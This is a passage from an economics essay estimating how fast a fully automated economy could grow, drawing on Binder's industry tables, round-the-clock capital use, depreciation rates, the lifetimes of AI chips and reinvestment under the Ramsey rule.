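Binder ran a version of this calculation for nearly all of his 398 industries. At his central elasticity, machinery and buildings per unit of output fall by more than half in 50% of these industries, and the use of robots and computers more than doubles in 50%. He warns against taking the resulting growth rates too seriously, for much the same reasons.

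### Capital that exists for people

Some capital serves workers rather than production, and an automated plant could operate without it. Estimating this saving requires no guess about elasticities, and Binder is more confident in it than in his other adjustments to present methods.

He went through the input-output tables row by row and removed office buildings, shops and hotels. He kept warehouses, factories and other process buildings, but cut their cost by 10% because they would no longer need facilities such as bathrooms, locker rooms and staff car parks. He also cut the cost of vehicles and mobile machinery by 10%, since they would not need driver's cabs or dashboards. The largest savings come from offices, both owned and rented.

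Firms would also stop buying services for managing employees. Payroll and human resources are easy to remove, but legal advice, accounting and consulting are harder to divide. An automated company would not need employment lawyers, though it would still need audits and decisions about where to invest. Binder removes part of these services and calls the fraction a crude estimate. The 10% reductions are also rough.

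Together, these cuts raise growth from 0.79 to 1.15 a year, with the cost of robots and computers included and plants running day and night except for necessary stops. Those rates assume that new capital is productive immediately. With the shortest demonstrated construction times, growth rises from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, so construction delays remove almost half of the gain.

An automated economy would not get this saving immediately, because it would inherit factories designed for people and offices that can't easily become foundries. The lower requirement applies to new plants, which would soon make up most of the capital stock in an economy that doubles every year.

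### Running every plant like the better ones

Binder assumes that automated management could close about a third of the productivity gap between average and leading plants. He bases this on a 2019 study in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues related productivity differences to management practices, research, spending on information technology and workers' education. AI could plausibly supply all four. Binder's method implies an improvement of about 12% for a typical manufacturing industry, and he assumes 10% elsewhere.

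The effect on growth is smaller than that, because Binder assigns half of the improvement to saving labour, which is already cheap. The other half saves all inputs equally, so machinery and materials per unit of output fall by only about 6%. In the main case, that would lower the ratio from 3 to 2.8. The evidence for the even split is indirect, because it comes from studies of how technology changed over time rather than from comparisons between plants.

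Forethought is much more optimistic. It estimates that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and that superhuman control of machines and robots might shorten doubling times by a factor of two to four. Tripling output from the same capital would cut the capital-to-output ratio from 3 to 1. But leading firms often owe part of their advantage to brands, good locations or better equipment, which an AI manager could not copy without further investment. Binder's smaller estimate is safer because it is based on output per unit of all inputs and is meant to count only what management can change. It could still be too low if AI managers are much better than the best human ones.

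### Why older methods grow faster

Binder's free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947, mainly because firms replaced workers with machinery. That was the right choice at the wages they paid, even though it made the economy slower at reproducing its own capital.

Which production method is better depends on the price of labour. Suppose an old steel mill has $60 million of plant and 500 workers, and a modern mill makes the same amount of steel with $120 million of plant and 50 workers. If each worker costs $70,000 a year and capital costs 15% a year in interest and wear, labour and capital would cost $44 million a year at the old mill and $21.5 million at the modern one, making the modern mill the better investment.

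If robots and computers replace the workers at a cost of $0.15 per dollar of yearly wages, the old mill needs about $5 million of them, which brings its total capital to $65 million. The modern mill needs about $121 million in total. An economy growing as fast as possible would build the old mill, because the same investment produces nearly twice as much steel. If robots and computers cost ten times as much, the totals are $112.5 million and $125 million, and most of the advantage disappears. Older methods therefore depend more than modern ones on cheap robots and computers.

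The argument that rising wages encourage automation goes back at least to H. J. Habakkuk's 1962 work on American and British technology, according to Trammell and Korinek. Machines have also improved faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's productivity at individual tasks has historically grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's. Better machines should reduce the capital needed for any one task, but firms gave them so many additional tasks that capital per unit of output still rose in Binder's industries.

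Other explanations probably account for part of the decline. Some of the plant that firms have added since 1947 controls pollution, and a country that kept its present environmental rules would still need it. The starting year is also unusual. Investment had been weak during the Depression, and the war had diverted much of it to military uses, so American firms may have had less plant than they wanted. Binder applies the same 2017 figures for spare capacity to every year. If factories in 1947 ran closer to their limits than in 2017, his calculation overstates how much more they could produce.

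But the true decline could also be larger than the tables show. The 1947 table has 192 industries and the 2017 table has 398, and Binder thinks that averaging industries together lowers the calculated rate.

### Combining methods from different years

A modern economy can't go back entirely to the production methods of 1947, because no industry made robots or AI chips then. Binder therefore treats each year's economy as an island with its own production methods. The 2017 island supplies all the robots and computers. The islands otherwise trade only goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, and each island has to provide its own construction and business services.

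The fastest-growing combination uses the oldest tables for most heavy industrial goods and 1987 data for most machinery. This pattern fits the labour-saving investment explanation, since capital requirements have risen most in heavy industry. It also reflects the limits of the data, because older tables often lack a category for modern machinery or describe a product too different to compare.

The growth rate is 1.12 a year if the economy can choose older methods only for goods that Binder can compare in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and if capital that serves people is removed. Physical units don't fully capture changes in other products, such as a grade of metal that has become purer. For a further group, he has only inflation-adjusted sales, so any error in the official price index causes an error in the estimate of capital needed.

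Binder's method also leaves out some possible gains because it does not let a producer combine, for example, a 1947 furnace with a 2017 control system. Poorer countries might offer further labour-intensive methods that are still in use. In the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says he expects Chinese data would give somewhat faster growth because production in China uses more labour, but he could not find reliable figures.

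### Binder's range of one to two a year

The table combines these adjustments. Every row includes the cost of robots and computers and assumes nearly continuous operation, rapid construction and reinvestment of all output.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 |
| 2017 methods without capital and services for people | 0.88 | 9 |
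| The same, with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour per machine | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 |
| Older methods for goods compared in physical units, without capital and services for people | 1.12 | 7 |
| Older methods for all 97 comparable goods, with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 |

The central range of 1 to 2 a year reflects Binder's judgement about which adjustments to believe and is not a statistical margin of error. The last row leaves out the allowance for more labour per machine because older methods already use more labour, so adding it would count the same gain twice.

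The lower half of the range has better support. A rate of about 1.1 requires only removing offices and similar capital, and using older methods for goods that Binder can count in physical units. A rate of 1.7 or more also requires management gains, inflation-adjusted comparisons between very different machines, and cheaper, shorter-lived equipment whose possible savings are mostly guesses generated by an AI model. All the rates depend on cheap computing, especially the higher ones, whose methods use more machine labour.

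## Running capital around the clock

A machine shop with one day shift runs about 40 hours a week. For the other 128 hours its lathes stand idle, because the people who operate them have gone home. Robots could work through nights and weekends. If the shop ran for 80 hours at the same pace, it would produce twice as much with the same lathes, and its capital-output ratio would halve. In general,

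**new v = v × old weekly hours / new weekly hours**

The gain for a whole economy is smaller, because refineries, chip plants and power grids already run day and night. Binder's free-labour growth rate for the United States rises from 0.61 a year at present running hours to between 0.77 and 1.38, depending on how much idle time automation removes. The evidence better supports the lower half of that range.

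### Why firms leave machines idle

People want extra pay to work at night. Shapiro (1996), in *Macroeconomic Implications of Variation in the Workweek of Capital*, puts the premium at 25% or more.

Suppose a shop has $300,000 of equipment, which costs $45,000 a year (15%) in interest and wear. To double its output, the owner can either buy a second set of equipment for a second day crew or hire a night crew to use the first set. Hiring a night crew saves the $45,000 a year that a second set would cost, but night wages are 25% higher. With a crew of two at $70,000 each, the wage premium is $35,000 a year, so the night shift is cheaper. With a crew of four, the premium is $70,000, so buying a second set is cheaper, even though both sets are idle at night.

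Plants with a lot of capital per worker tend to run the most hours. Gorodnichenko and Shapiro (2011), in *Using the Survey of Plant Capacity to Measure Capital Utilization*, distinguish assembly lines, workstation plants such as garment factories, and continuous-process plants such as oil refineries. Continuous-process plants usually run three shifts a day, seven days a week. Robots don't need extra pay for night work, and they cost their owners money even when idle, so automation would push the other plants towards the same schedule.

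### How many hours capital works now

Estimates of how many hours a week factory capital now runs vary widely. Shapiro's figure for American manufacturing between 1974 and 1992 is 97 hours, from a survey that asked plants when they operated. Estimates based on the number of workers on late shifts are much lower, partly because they miss weekend work. Gorodnichenko and Shapiro report that the average is as low as 55 hours by some measures. Going from 97 hours to the full 168 would raise output by 73%, while going from 55 would triple it.

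One difficulty in measuring how long capital runs each day is choosing how to average across plants. If two plants have equal capital and equal crews per shift, but one runs eight hours a day and the other 24, their capital runs 16 hours a day on average. Shapiro points out that weighting by employment instead gives 20 hours, because the second plant has three times as many employees.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Methodology*, the current American survey weights every plant in an industry equally when averaging weekly hours, so a small workshop counts as much as a steelworks. If large plants run longer, this understates the hours of the average dollar of capital. The Bureau's *Instructions for the Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2005) tell plants whose departments keep different hours to report the longest, which overstates their hours.

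The change in running hours over time is clearer than their level. The economist Murray Foss compared similar surveys from different years and found long-run growth in night work. Shapiro found that the trend continued after 1974, at about 0.2 hours a week each year, and that one in four production workers in manufacturing worked at night. Running hours began to fall in the mid-1990s, according to Gorodnichenko and Shapiro, so firms had evidently not been moving steadily towards continuous operation on their own.

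Outside manufacturing, *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that capital runs for 40 hours a week in construction, 46 in mining and 140 in utilities. The first two figures are employees' average working hours. The construction figure may be about right, since most building sites have one crew. The mining figure is probably far too low, because a mine with three shifts of 46-hour workers keeps its trucks and crushers running for most of the week.

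### Hours and capacity

The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) reports the better-known utilisation figures, which compare actual output with the most that an industry could sustain on a realistic work schedule with normal downtime. A machine shop that is fully busy for 40 hours a week can therefore be at 100% of capacity while its lathes stand idle for three quarters of the week. The last column below shows how much more each industry could produce by reaching the Federal Reserve's estimate of its capacity.

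| Industry | Utilisation, June 2026 | Average, 1972–2025 | Possible rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum and coal products | 88.2% | 85.5% | 13% |
| Mining | 87.4% | 85.2% | 14% |
| Machinery | 81.5% | 78.2% | 23% |
| Fabricated metals | 76.9% | 78.5% | 30% |
| Semiconductors and related components | 72.2% | 79.1% | 39% |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 69.6% | 74.4% | 44% |
| Utilities | 69.5% | 84.0% | 44% |
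| Primary metals | 67.6% | 77.1% | 48% |

Manufacturing as a whole ran at 75.9% of capacity in September 2026. It has passed 90% only in wartime, and no broad group of industries has ever reached 100%, according to the Federal Reserve. Weak demand and a shortage of workers explain some of the unused capacity, and full automation with full reinvestment would remove both. But plants would still stop when a supplier was late or one machine broke down.

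### Which capital gains

Construction equipment, machine shops and assembly plants have the most idle hours. Running factory machines around the clock also gets more use out of the buildings that house them. Offices stand empty at night too, but an automated economy would need few of them.

The table shows an invented industrial economy that needs $150 of capital to produce $100 a year, the same 1.5-year ratio as Binder's fastest-growing mix. Most machines can run for 150 hours a week, which leaves 18 for maintenance. Every industry's output stays the same, so the last column shows how much capital the economy would need if it ran that capital for more hours a week.

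| Capital | Value now | Weekly hours now | Weekly hours after | Value needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction equipment and machine shops | $45 | 40 | 150 | $12 |
| Factories with two shifts | $45 | 80 | 150 | $24 |
| Power grids, refineries and chip plants | $60 | 140 | 140 | $60 |
| **Total or average** | **$150** | **92** | **144** | **$96** |

The capital-output ratio falls by 36%, from 1.5 to 0.96. With 5% annual depreciation and full reinvestment, the growth rate rises from 0.62 to 0.99 a year, and the doubling time falls from 1.1 years to 0.7. If all the capital had initially run 40 hours a week, the ratio would have fallen to 0.4.

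Continuous plants limit the gain, because the ratio would still be 0.6 even if the economy needed none of the other two groups' capital. This result depends on the invented split between the groups, though the average of 92 hours is close to the 97 that Shapiro reports for factories.

The effect is even smaller in the main case, where the capital-to-output ratio is three years, because housing accounts for 1.2 of those years and is already used at night. If the other 1.8 years of capital shrank by 36%, the ratio would fall to 2.35 and the doubling time from 2.4 years to 1.8.

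### Binder's three higher settings

Binder divides each industry's capital requirement by the factor by which its plants could increase output. If an industry now makes 80% of what it could at a higher setting, it needs only 80% as much capital per unit of output at that setting. Materials per unit stay the same. The ratios in the table assume 5% wear.

| Setting | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Implied ratio (years) |
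|---|---|---|---|
| Present operation | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.1 |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 0.50 | 0.7 |

Including robots and computers at Binder's central cost lowers the three higher rates to 0.72, 0.79 and 1.26.

Binder describes full production as having no machine idle during the hours a plant already staffs. But in its 2005 instructions for the survey behind the figure, the Census Bureau asked managers for the most their plant could make under normal conditions and let them assume any number of shifts they could realistically sustain. Some of the rise from 0.61 to 0.77 may therefore come from longer hours.

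Emergency production is the most a plant could sustain for at least a year in a war or natural disaster, running as close to 168 hours a week as possible. The Census Bureau tells managers to assume that they and their suppliers can get all the labour, materials and power they need. Managers may also count output from old machines that would need extensive reconditioning and from extra work contracted out to other firms. If many plants count on the same contractors, the sum of their answers overstates what industry could produce.

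**168 hours a week** means every plant runs nonstop. Binder calculates this rate from average weekly hours and treats it as a theoretical maximum, because tools wear out and equipment has to cool. He expects an automated economy to operate between the emergency setting and this one.

The gap between those two settings seems too large for downtime alone to explain. The growth rates imply that a dollar of capital would produce about 36% more than now at the emergency setting and 117% more at 168 hours. If downtime were the only difference, plants would have to stop for about 60 hours a week in an emergency, which is well above minimal downtime.

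One explanation is that managers are too cautious. They answer for the plant as it is, where one slow furnace or paint line limits everything else. Also, only 40–45% of the plants that the Census Bureau contacts respond. The other explanation is that the 168-hour calculation starts from hours that are too low. If mines ran only 46 hours a week, they could produce 3.7 times as much by running continuously, but the Federal Reserve puts them at 87% of sustainable capacity. Factory averages that ignore plant size may also be too low.

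The second explanation probably accounts for more of the gap, because it rests on identifiable problems in the data. That makes 1.38 too high even as a theoretical limit on running hours, and a rate much nearer 0.85 is more likely in practice. Machines could still exceed the limit by running faster, but an assembly line can speed up only a little, and a refinery can process only a little more crude per minute.

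### If machines wear out faster

The growth rates above assume that a machine loses the same share of its value each year however many hours it runs. This assumption is easy to make from the statistics, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates wear from the age at which firms retire their assets.

Suppose instead that all wear comes from use. If m is output per unit of capital as a multiple of today's, the growth rates under the two assumptions, with full reinvestment, are

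**g = m/v − δ** (wear depends on time)

**g = m/v − mδ** (wear depends on use)

In the second case, running capital twice as long doubles both production and wear, so the growth rate exactly doubles. In the first case, wear doesn't increase with running time, so the growth rate slightly more than doubles. If running time is multiplied by m, the growth rates in the two cases differ by (m − 1)δ, where δ is the original rate of wear. This difference is small when growth is much faster than wear.

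Binder finds that wear in proportion to use would lower the emergency rate by about 2.5 percentage points, from 0.85 to about 0.83, and the 168-hour rate by about 9 points, to 1.29. The doubling times would lengthen by only one to two weeks. The true loss is probably smaller, because rain and rust damage buildings and pipelines whether or not anyone uses them. Machines with moving parts wear more nearly in proportion to use, and could wear out faster than that if an owner in a hurry skipped their maintenance.

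Extra wear matters much more for an economy that reinvests little. In the main case with 20% reinvestment, growth is 1.7% a year. Doubling the hours that all capital runs raises growth to 8.3% if wear stays at 5%, but only to 3.3% if wear doubles too.

### Maintenance, peaks and materials

Some plants now use two shifts for production and the third for maintenance. With eight-hour shifts every day, they produce for 112 hours a week. If robots could do the maintenance in two hours a day, production would rise to 154 hours, a gain of 38%. Repairs that need a cold furnace or an empty tank would be harder to shorten, because using more or faster workers doesn't make a furnace cool sooner.

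Peaks in demand also leave capital partly idle, even if it never switches off. Suppose a power grid supplies 100 gigawatts for 12 hours by day and 60 gigawatts for 12 hours at night, when few factories run. It needs capacity for 100 gigawatts but supplies 80 on average. If factories used another 40 gigawatts at night, the same power stations and lines could supply 25% more electricity. Longer factory hours can therefore reduce the capital the grid needs per unit of electricity. An economy powered by solar panels would lose much of this advantage, because night-time production would need batteries.

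Materials are the tightest limit at the start. A machine shop that doubles its hours needs twice as much steel, and the emergency survey assumes that suppliers can deliver it. According to the Federal Reserve's June figures, American metal producers could raise output by about half before reaching capacity, and refineries by only an eighth. Binder's growth rates avoid this problem because they describe an economy whose industries have already reached the right proportions. In today's economy, many machine shops could not use their extra hours until someone had built more mines, mills and power stations to supply them.

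## Depreciation and how long machines should last

Most of the calculations so far assume that 5% of the capital stock wears out each year. A higher rate slows growth if nothing else changes, but it matters little when capital is cheap relative to what it produces. A fast-growing economy could even gain by building equipment that wears out sooner, if it costs much less to make.

### Wear and obsolescence

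A delivery van loses value as its engine and brakes wear out, and because it has fewer working years left. It also loses value through obsolescence if new vans use less fuel, even though it can still carry the same load. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) therefore distinguishes deterioration, which is lost capacity to work, from depreciation, which is lost value. In its accounts, value falls faster than capacity early in an asset's life.

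The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates most of its depreciation rates by dividing a fixed factor by the asset's expected life. For equipment without data on used prices, the factor is 1.65. Custom software with a life of five years therefore loses 1.65/5, or 33%, of its remaining value each year.

| Asset | Expected life (years) | Depreciation per year |
|---|---|---|
| New houses | 80 | 1.1% |
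| Highways and streets | 45 | 2.0% |
| Office buildings | 36 | 2.5% |
| Factory buildings | 31 | 3.1% |
| Electrical transmission equipment | 33 | 5.0% |
| Metalworking machines in machinery factories | 25 | 7.8% |
| Metalworking machines in car factories | 14 | 14% |
| Construction machinery | 10 | 16% |
| Light trucks | 17 | 19% |
| Custom software | 5 | 33% |
| Packaged software | 3 | 55% |

BEA has no fixed depreciation rate for computers and cars because it takes their depreciation directly from market prices. Office and accounting machines, a category related to computers, lose 31% of their value a year.

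No official figure separates wear from obsolescence. The two rates for metalworking machines suggest that obsolescence matters, since car makers probably replace many machines that still work when they change models. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that a large share of measured depreciation is obsolescence, which would disappear in an economy with fixed technology. Binder's growth rates assume fixed technology but use the full official depreciation rates, which by itself makes them slightly too low. If half of the 5% depreciation in the main case were obsolescence, removing it would shorten the doubling time from 2.4 years to 2.2.

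Owners also partly control how fast their machines wear out, because they decide what to repair. The economist Tilman Graff built a growth model in which the repair market determines the depreciation rate, and estimated that low-income countries might have 15% less capital than standard methods show. Cheap robot mechanics would lower the cost of repairs, but an economy that doubles every year or two has less reason to repair old machines.

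### If the official rates are wrong

Much of the evidence behind the American rates is old. Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff estimated many of them from used-asset prices in the 1970s, and BEA chose software lifetimes by judgement.

More recent studies find that buildings depreciate faster than the average of 3.7% a year in Hulten and Wykoff's work. Canadian estimates for structures are 6–8%. Sheharyar Bokhari and David Geltner used more than 100,000 American property sales in a 2019 study to estimate a rate of 6.6% for a 25-year-old commercial building. About half of that is the fall in the building's price, and the rest is what owners spend on new roofs, heating systems and other improvements. For office furniture, however, Statistics Canada uses a rate of 24%, which is lower than the American rate of 29%.

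An automated economy could grow faster if existing capital depreciates faster than assumed. More of past investment would have already worn out, so less capital would be producing today's output and the capital-output ratio would be lower than it seems.

An economy that invests 20% of output and grows at 1.7% a year settles at a capital-to-output ratio of 3 if depreciation is 5% a year, but at only 2.3 if depreciation is 7%. With full reinvestment, the economy with 7% depreciation would grow 36% a year and double in 1.9 years, compared with 2.4 years at 5% depreciation. An analyst who raised depreciation to 7% but kept the ratio at 3 would get 2.6 years, so the depreciation rate and the ratio need to come from the same estimate.

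### The cost of standing still

Replacing worn-out capital takes a share of output equal to the depreciation rate times the capital-to-output ratio, or δ × v. The table shows that share, and the doubling time with full reinvestment, for v = 3 and v = 1.

| Depreciation per year | Output needed to stand still, v = 3 | Doubling time, v = 3 (years) | Output needed to stand still, v = 1 | Doubling time, v = 1 (years) |
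|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 2.4 | 5% | 0.73 |
| 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 10% | 0.77 |
| 15% | 45% | 3.8 | 15% | 0.82 |
| 30% | 90% | 21 | 30% | 0.99 |

Raising depreciation from 5% to 15% adds more than a year to the doubling time at a capital-to-output ratio of three, but only about a month at a ratio of one. With a high ratio, the economy has more capital to maintain for each dollar it produces, so less output is left for expansion. Errors in the depreciation rate therefore matter much less in Binder's fastest-growing economy, which has a ratio of 1.5, than in the main case.

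### A younger capital stock

The basic formula assumes that capital loses the same fraction every year whatever its age. Suppose instead that every machine works perfectly for 20 years and then fails. In an economy that isn't growing, a twentieth of the machines fail each year. In a growing economy, fewer do, because the machines that are now 20 years old date from a time when the economy built far fewer of them. If T is the lifetime of a machine, the share that fails each year is

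**g/(e^(gT) − 1)**

| Growth per year | Average age of machines (years) | Share failing per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5% |
| 1.7% | 9.4 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 1.6% |
| 28% | 3.5 | 0.1% |
| 61% | 1.6 | Almost none |

A young stock with almost no failures would make the economy double only about a month sooner than in the main case. This estimate counts each machine at its price when new, because old machines produce as much as new ones until they fail. On that basis, an economy that has invested 20% of output while growing at 1.7% a year would own machines worth 3.4 years of output. The usual ratio of three counts old machines at a reduced value, so using it here would exaggerate the benefit of a young stock, giving a doubling time of 2.1 years instead of 2.4.

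Accidents and manufacturing defects can also destroy new machines, and rust starts early. A young stock avoids only the failures that come with age.

### Cheap machines that fail sooner

Fast growth also makes durability less valuable. If an economy grows at 28% a year for 30 years, it becomes about 5,000 times larger. A machine that lasts that long will spend most of its life as a negligible part of the capital stock. Its early output matters far more than what it produces later, because the economy can use that early output to build other machines.

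Interest rates lead investors to the same conclusion. At 5% interest, a machine that works steadily for ten years is worth about half as much as one that works for 30. At 28%, the ten-year machine is worth 94% as much, so it would be the better purchase if it were more than 6% cheaper.

Suppose engineers could halve the capital needed per unit of annual output, from 3 units to 1.5, but the new capital lost 20% of its value each year instead of 5%. With full reinvestment, growth would be 1/1.5 − 0.20, or 47% a year, and the doubling time would fall from 2.4 years to 1.5. The share of output needed to offset depreciation would rise from 15% to 30%, but each remaining dollar would buy twice as much productive capacity. The new design would give faster growth as long as its depreciation stayed below 38% a year.

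But if the economy reinvested only 20% of its output, switching to the cheaper design would turn growth of 1.7% a year into a decline of 6.7% a year. Durable capital makes sense today because economies spend most of their investment on replacing existing capital.

### How far designs could change

Binder estimates the gain from cheaper capital by assuming that present designs are the best available at an interest rate of 5%. He models the trade-off with a power law. If k is the capital now needed per unit of output, r is the interest rate and a redesign divides k by φ, a power law gives the yearly cost of capital as

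**rk/φ + δkφ^α**

The first term is interest, which falls as capital gets cheaper. The second is the cost of replacing worn-out capital, which rises. For present designs to be the best at 5% interest, the exponent α must be 0.05/δ. The best design at any other interest rate then has

**φ = (r/0.05)^(1/(1 + α))**

At 28% interest, a building that now loses 3.3% of its value a year should use half as much capital and lose 19% a year. Equipment that now loses 15% a year should use just over a quarter as much capital and lose 84%. These are extreme extrapolations from designs that firms chose at low interest rates, and Binder considers his own unrestricted results very unrealistic.

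Many parts can't be made much cheaper. A foundation has to carry its building, a power line needs enough metal for its current, and a furnace lining has to withstand the heat. Binder therefore sets a limit for each type of capital, using the AI model Claude's estimates of how much room each good's main components had for redesign. No measurements support the individual limits. Binder thinks their combined effect is more reliable, because most types of capital contain a core that designers can't reduce.

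With these limits, Binder's growth rate for 2017 methods rises from 0.68 to just under 0.85 a year, which shortens the doubling time from 12 months to about 10. About half the gain comes from factories and other non-residential structures. Computers have one of the loosest limits, but they contribute less than 0.005 to the growth rate because they are a small part of the stock.

Binder also tries a uniform 10% reduction in capital per unit of output, which he thinks is probably conservative. In his combined estimates of 1.28–1.41 and 1.69–1.84 a year, the lower end of each range uses this reduction and the higher end uses the limits for each type of capital.

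Solar power shows how much more a complete redesign might achieve. According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy needed to make them, and most of their mass protects them outdoors for decades. Binder designed a system to last one year instead of 25. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, it would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to make it.

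Replacing the short-lived system would take about 3% of its energy output, compared with 4% for today's panels over a 25-year life, and the short-lived system could expand far faster. Some of the improvement comes from solar cells that manufacturers don't yet make at scale, not just from the shorter life.

Frequent replacement also spreads new technology faster. Samy Soliman found that energy use per unit of output fell by 14% in industries at the 75th percentile of depreciation rates, relative to those at the 25th. Binder's growth rates leave out this benefit.

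### How long AI chips last

Companies disagree about the useful life of AI hardware. In early 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. That November, the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years, when new models appear every two or three. Amin Vahdat, who runs AI infrastructure at Google, said the same autumn that Google's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still in full use.

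BEA's method for equipment implies depreciation of 28–33% a year for a life of five or six years, 55% for three years, and about 21% for eight. The accounting lives are forecasts that also affect reported profits, so Google's continued use of old chips is better evidence of how long the hardware can physically last. It doesn't show how much those chips are worth, though, because a company short of computing power may keep running hardware it would no longer buy.

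Physical failures seem too rare to explain such high depreciation rates. While training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta recorded about 220 faults in chips or their memory over 54 days, on a system of 16,384 chips. That is about 9 faults per 100 chips a year, and not every fault destroys a chip.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, similarly suggests that AI hardware might lose 5% of its value each year to physical decay and another 20–30% to obsolescence. He presents these figures as plausible rather than measured, and uses them to argue that rapid progress could stop capital from accumulating. If depreciation is 30% and savers want a 3% return, new capital must produce at least 33% of its value every year. Capital produces exactly that much in the main case, so an economy made up entirely of AI hardware would only just meet the requirement.

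But most of an automated economy's capital would be buildings and ordinary machinery. The table applies 30% depreciation only to computing capital and 5% to everything else. It uses Binder's fastest-growing mix, with robots included.

| Computing per worker, relative to Binder's figure | Computing as a share of capital | Doubling time if it loses 5% a year (years) | Doubling time if it loses 30% a year (years) |
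|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 16% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 30 times | 37% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 100 times | 66% | 4.1 | More than 100 |

Short-lived chips are therefore a serious problem only if replacing a worker takes far more computing than Binder assumes.

### When invention speeds up

Faster invention could make all kinds of equipment obsolete sooner, not just chips. Jones and Tonetti found that machines have improved faster than people, which suggests that some of this obsolescence is already happening, and AI researchers could speed it up.

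But obsolescence reduces the value of a machine without reducing what it can produce. Suppose new machines improve by a rate p each year at the same price, and physical wear takes a rate w. Old machines then lose value at w + p, so the value of the capital stock grows at s/v − w − p. Each dollar of capital also becomes more productive at rate p, because a dollar now buys a better machine. Adding this improvement gives the growth of output:

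**g = s/v − w − p + p = s/v − w**

The loss from obsolescence cancels out, so it should not be counted as wear. With a capital-to-output ratio of 1.5, yearly wear of 5% and yearly improvement of 25%, counting obsolescence as wear would give a doubling time of 1.9 years. The correct doubling time is 1.1 years at first and falls as better machines lower the ratio. If most of the 30% in the table of computing costs is obsolescence, that table is too pessimistic for the same reason.

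Albrecht's argument applies better to private investors. Someone who buys a chip loses money when its price falls, while some of the benefits of the next model go to the people who buy and use that model. Investors may therefore demand high returns or delay purchases, even when the economy would grow faster if they bought now.

Obsolescence also causes a real loss when it leads owners to scrap equipment that still works. Suppose a chip earns $1 an hour when new and costs 30 cents an hour in electricity and space. If better chips reduce its earnings by 20% a year, the chip stops being worth running after about five and a half years. At 40% a year, this happens in less than two and a half years. The electricity and space can then go to a better chip, which limits the loss.

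Specialised plant is more exposed to obsolescence, because its owner may have no other use for it. When telephone companies adopted optical fibre, whole copper networks became obsolete. A factory built around one kind of chip or battery could suddenly lose its value too. An economy that invents quickly would therefore have reason to prefer general-purpose buildings and machines, even if they cost somewhat more.

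## Consumption and the reinvested share

Most of the growth rates so far are for an economy that reinvests everything, but Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce. In the main case, replacing worn-out capital takes 15% of gross output, so the economy grows only if it reinvests some of the other 85%, its net output.

"Reinvesting half" can therefore mean two things. If an economy with $300 of capital and $100 of yearly output reinvests half its gross output, $15 of the $50 replaces worn-out capital and $35 adds to the stock, which gives the doubling time of 5.9 years calculated earlier. If it reinvests half its net output, it replaces the worn-out capital first and then adds half of the remaining $85, or $42.50, to the stock. The stock then grows by 14.2% a year and doubles in 4.9 years.

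These figures use a fixed capital-output ratio of three. In the earlier three-sector version of the main case, the ratio was two for capital goods and 3.25 for household consumption including housing, so the average falls as the economy reinvests more. The table compares the fixed ratio with one that varies with the reinvested share.

| Gross output reinvested | Doubling time, fixed ratio of 3 (years) | Ratio for the actual mix (years) | Doubling time for the actual mix (years) |
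|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 30% | 14 | 2.9 | 13 |
| 20% | 42 | 3.0 | 42 |
| 15% | No growth | 3.1 | No growth |

The fixed capital-to-output ratio is a good approximation when the economy consumes most of its output, but a poor one when it reinvests nearly everything. It also understates how much consumption slows growth. Going from full to half reinvestment multiplies the doubling time by 2.4 if the ratio is fixed, but by more than three if the ratio changes with the mix of output, because household goods and houses need capital of their own.

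Reinvesting more lowers consumption now and raises it later. With a capital-to-output ratio fixed at three and initial output of $100 a year, an economy that reinvests 80% of its output starts by consuming $20 a year, while one that reinvests 50% starts by consuming $50. The first economy's consumption catches up after nine years and is three times the second's after 20. How much people would reinvest depends on how they weigh consumption in the early years against consumption later.

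### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually predict saving with a rule from Frank Ramsey's 1928 work. The rule compares a dollar of consumption today with what that dollar would buy later if invested.

In a fully automated economy, all income goes to the owners of capital and other property. In the main case, a dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year and loses 5 cents to wear, so the return is about 28%. Owners still have two reasons to consume a dollar now instead of investing it. One is impatience, the rate at which they discount the future simply because it is later. The other is that they expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will be worth less to them.

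The parameter η (eta) measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. When consumption rises by 1%, that value falls by about η%. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before at η = 1, about a third as much at η = 1.5 and a quarter as much at η = 2. A high η means people see little point in giving up consumption now to make their richer future selves richer still.

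If consumption grows at rate g, the value of an extra dollar falls by ηg a year. People will go on postponing consumption until the return on saving only just covers this fall and their impatience, so return = impatience + ηg. Rearranging gives the Ramsey rule:

**growth = (return − impatience) / η**

With a return of 28.3%, impatience of 1% and η = 1.5, growth is 27.3/1.5, or 18.2% a year. The table gives the results for other values, with the capital-to-output ratio fixed at three.

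| η | Output reinvested, impatience 1% | Doubling time (years) | Output reinvested, impatience 10% | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 2.5 | 70% | 3.8 |
| 1.5 | 70% | 3.8 | 52% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 56% | 5.1 | 43% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 42% | 7.6 | 33% | 11 |

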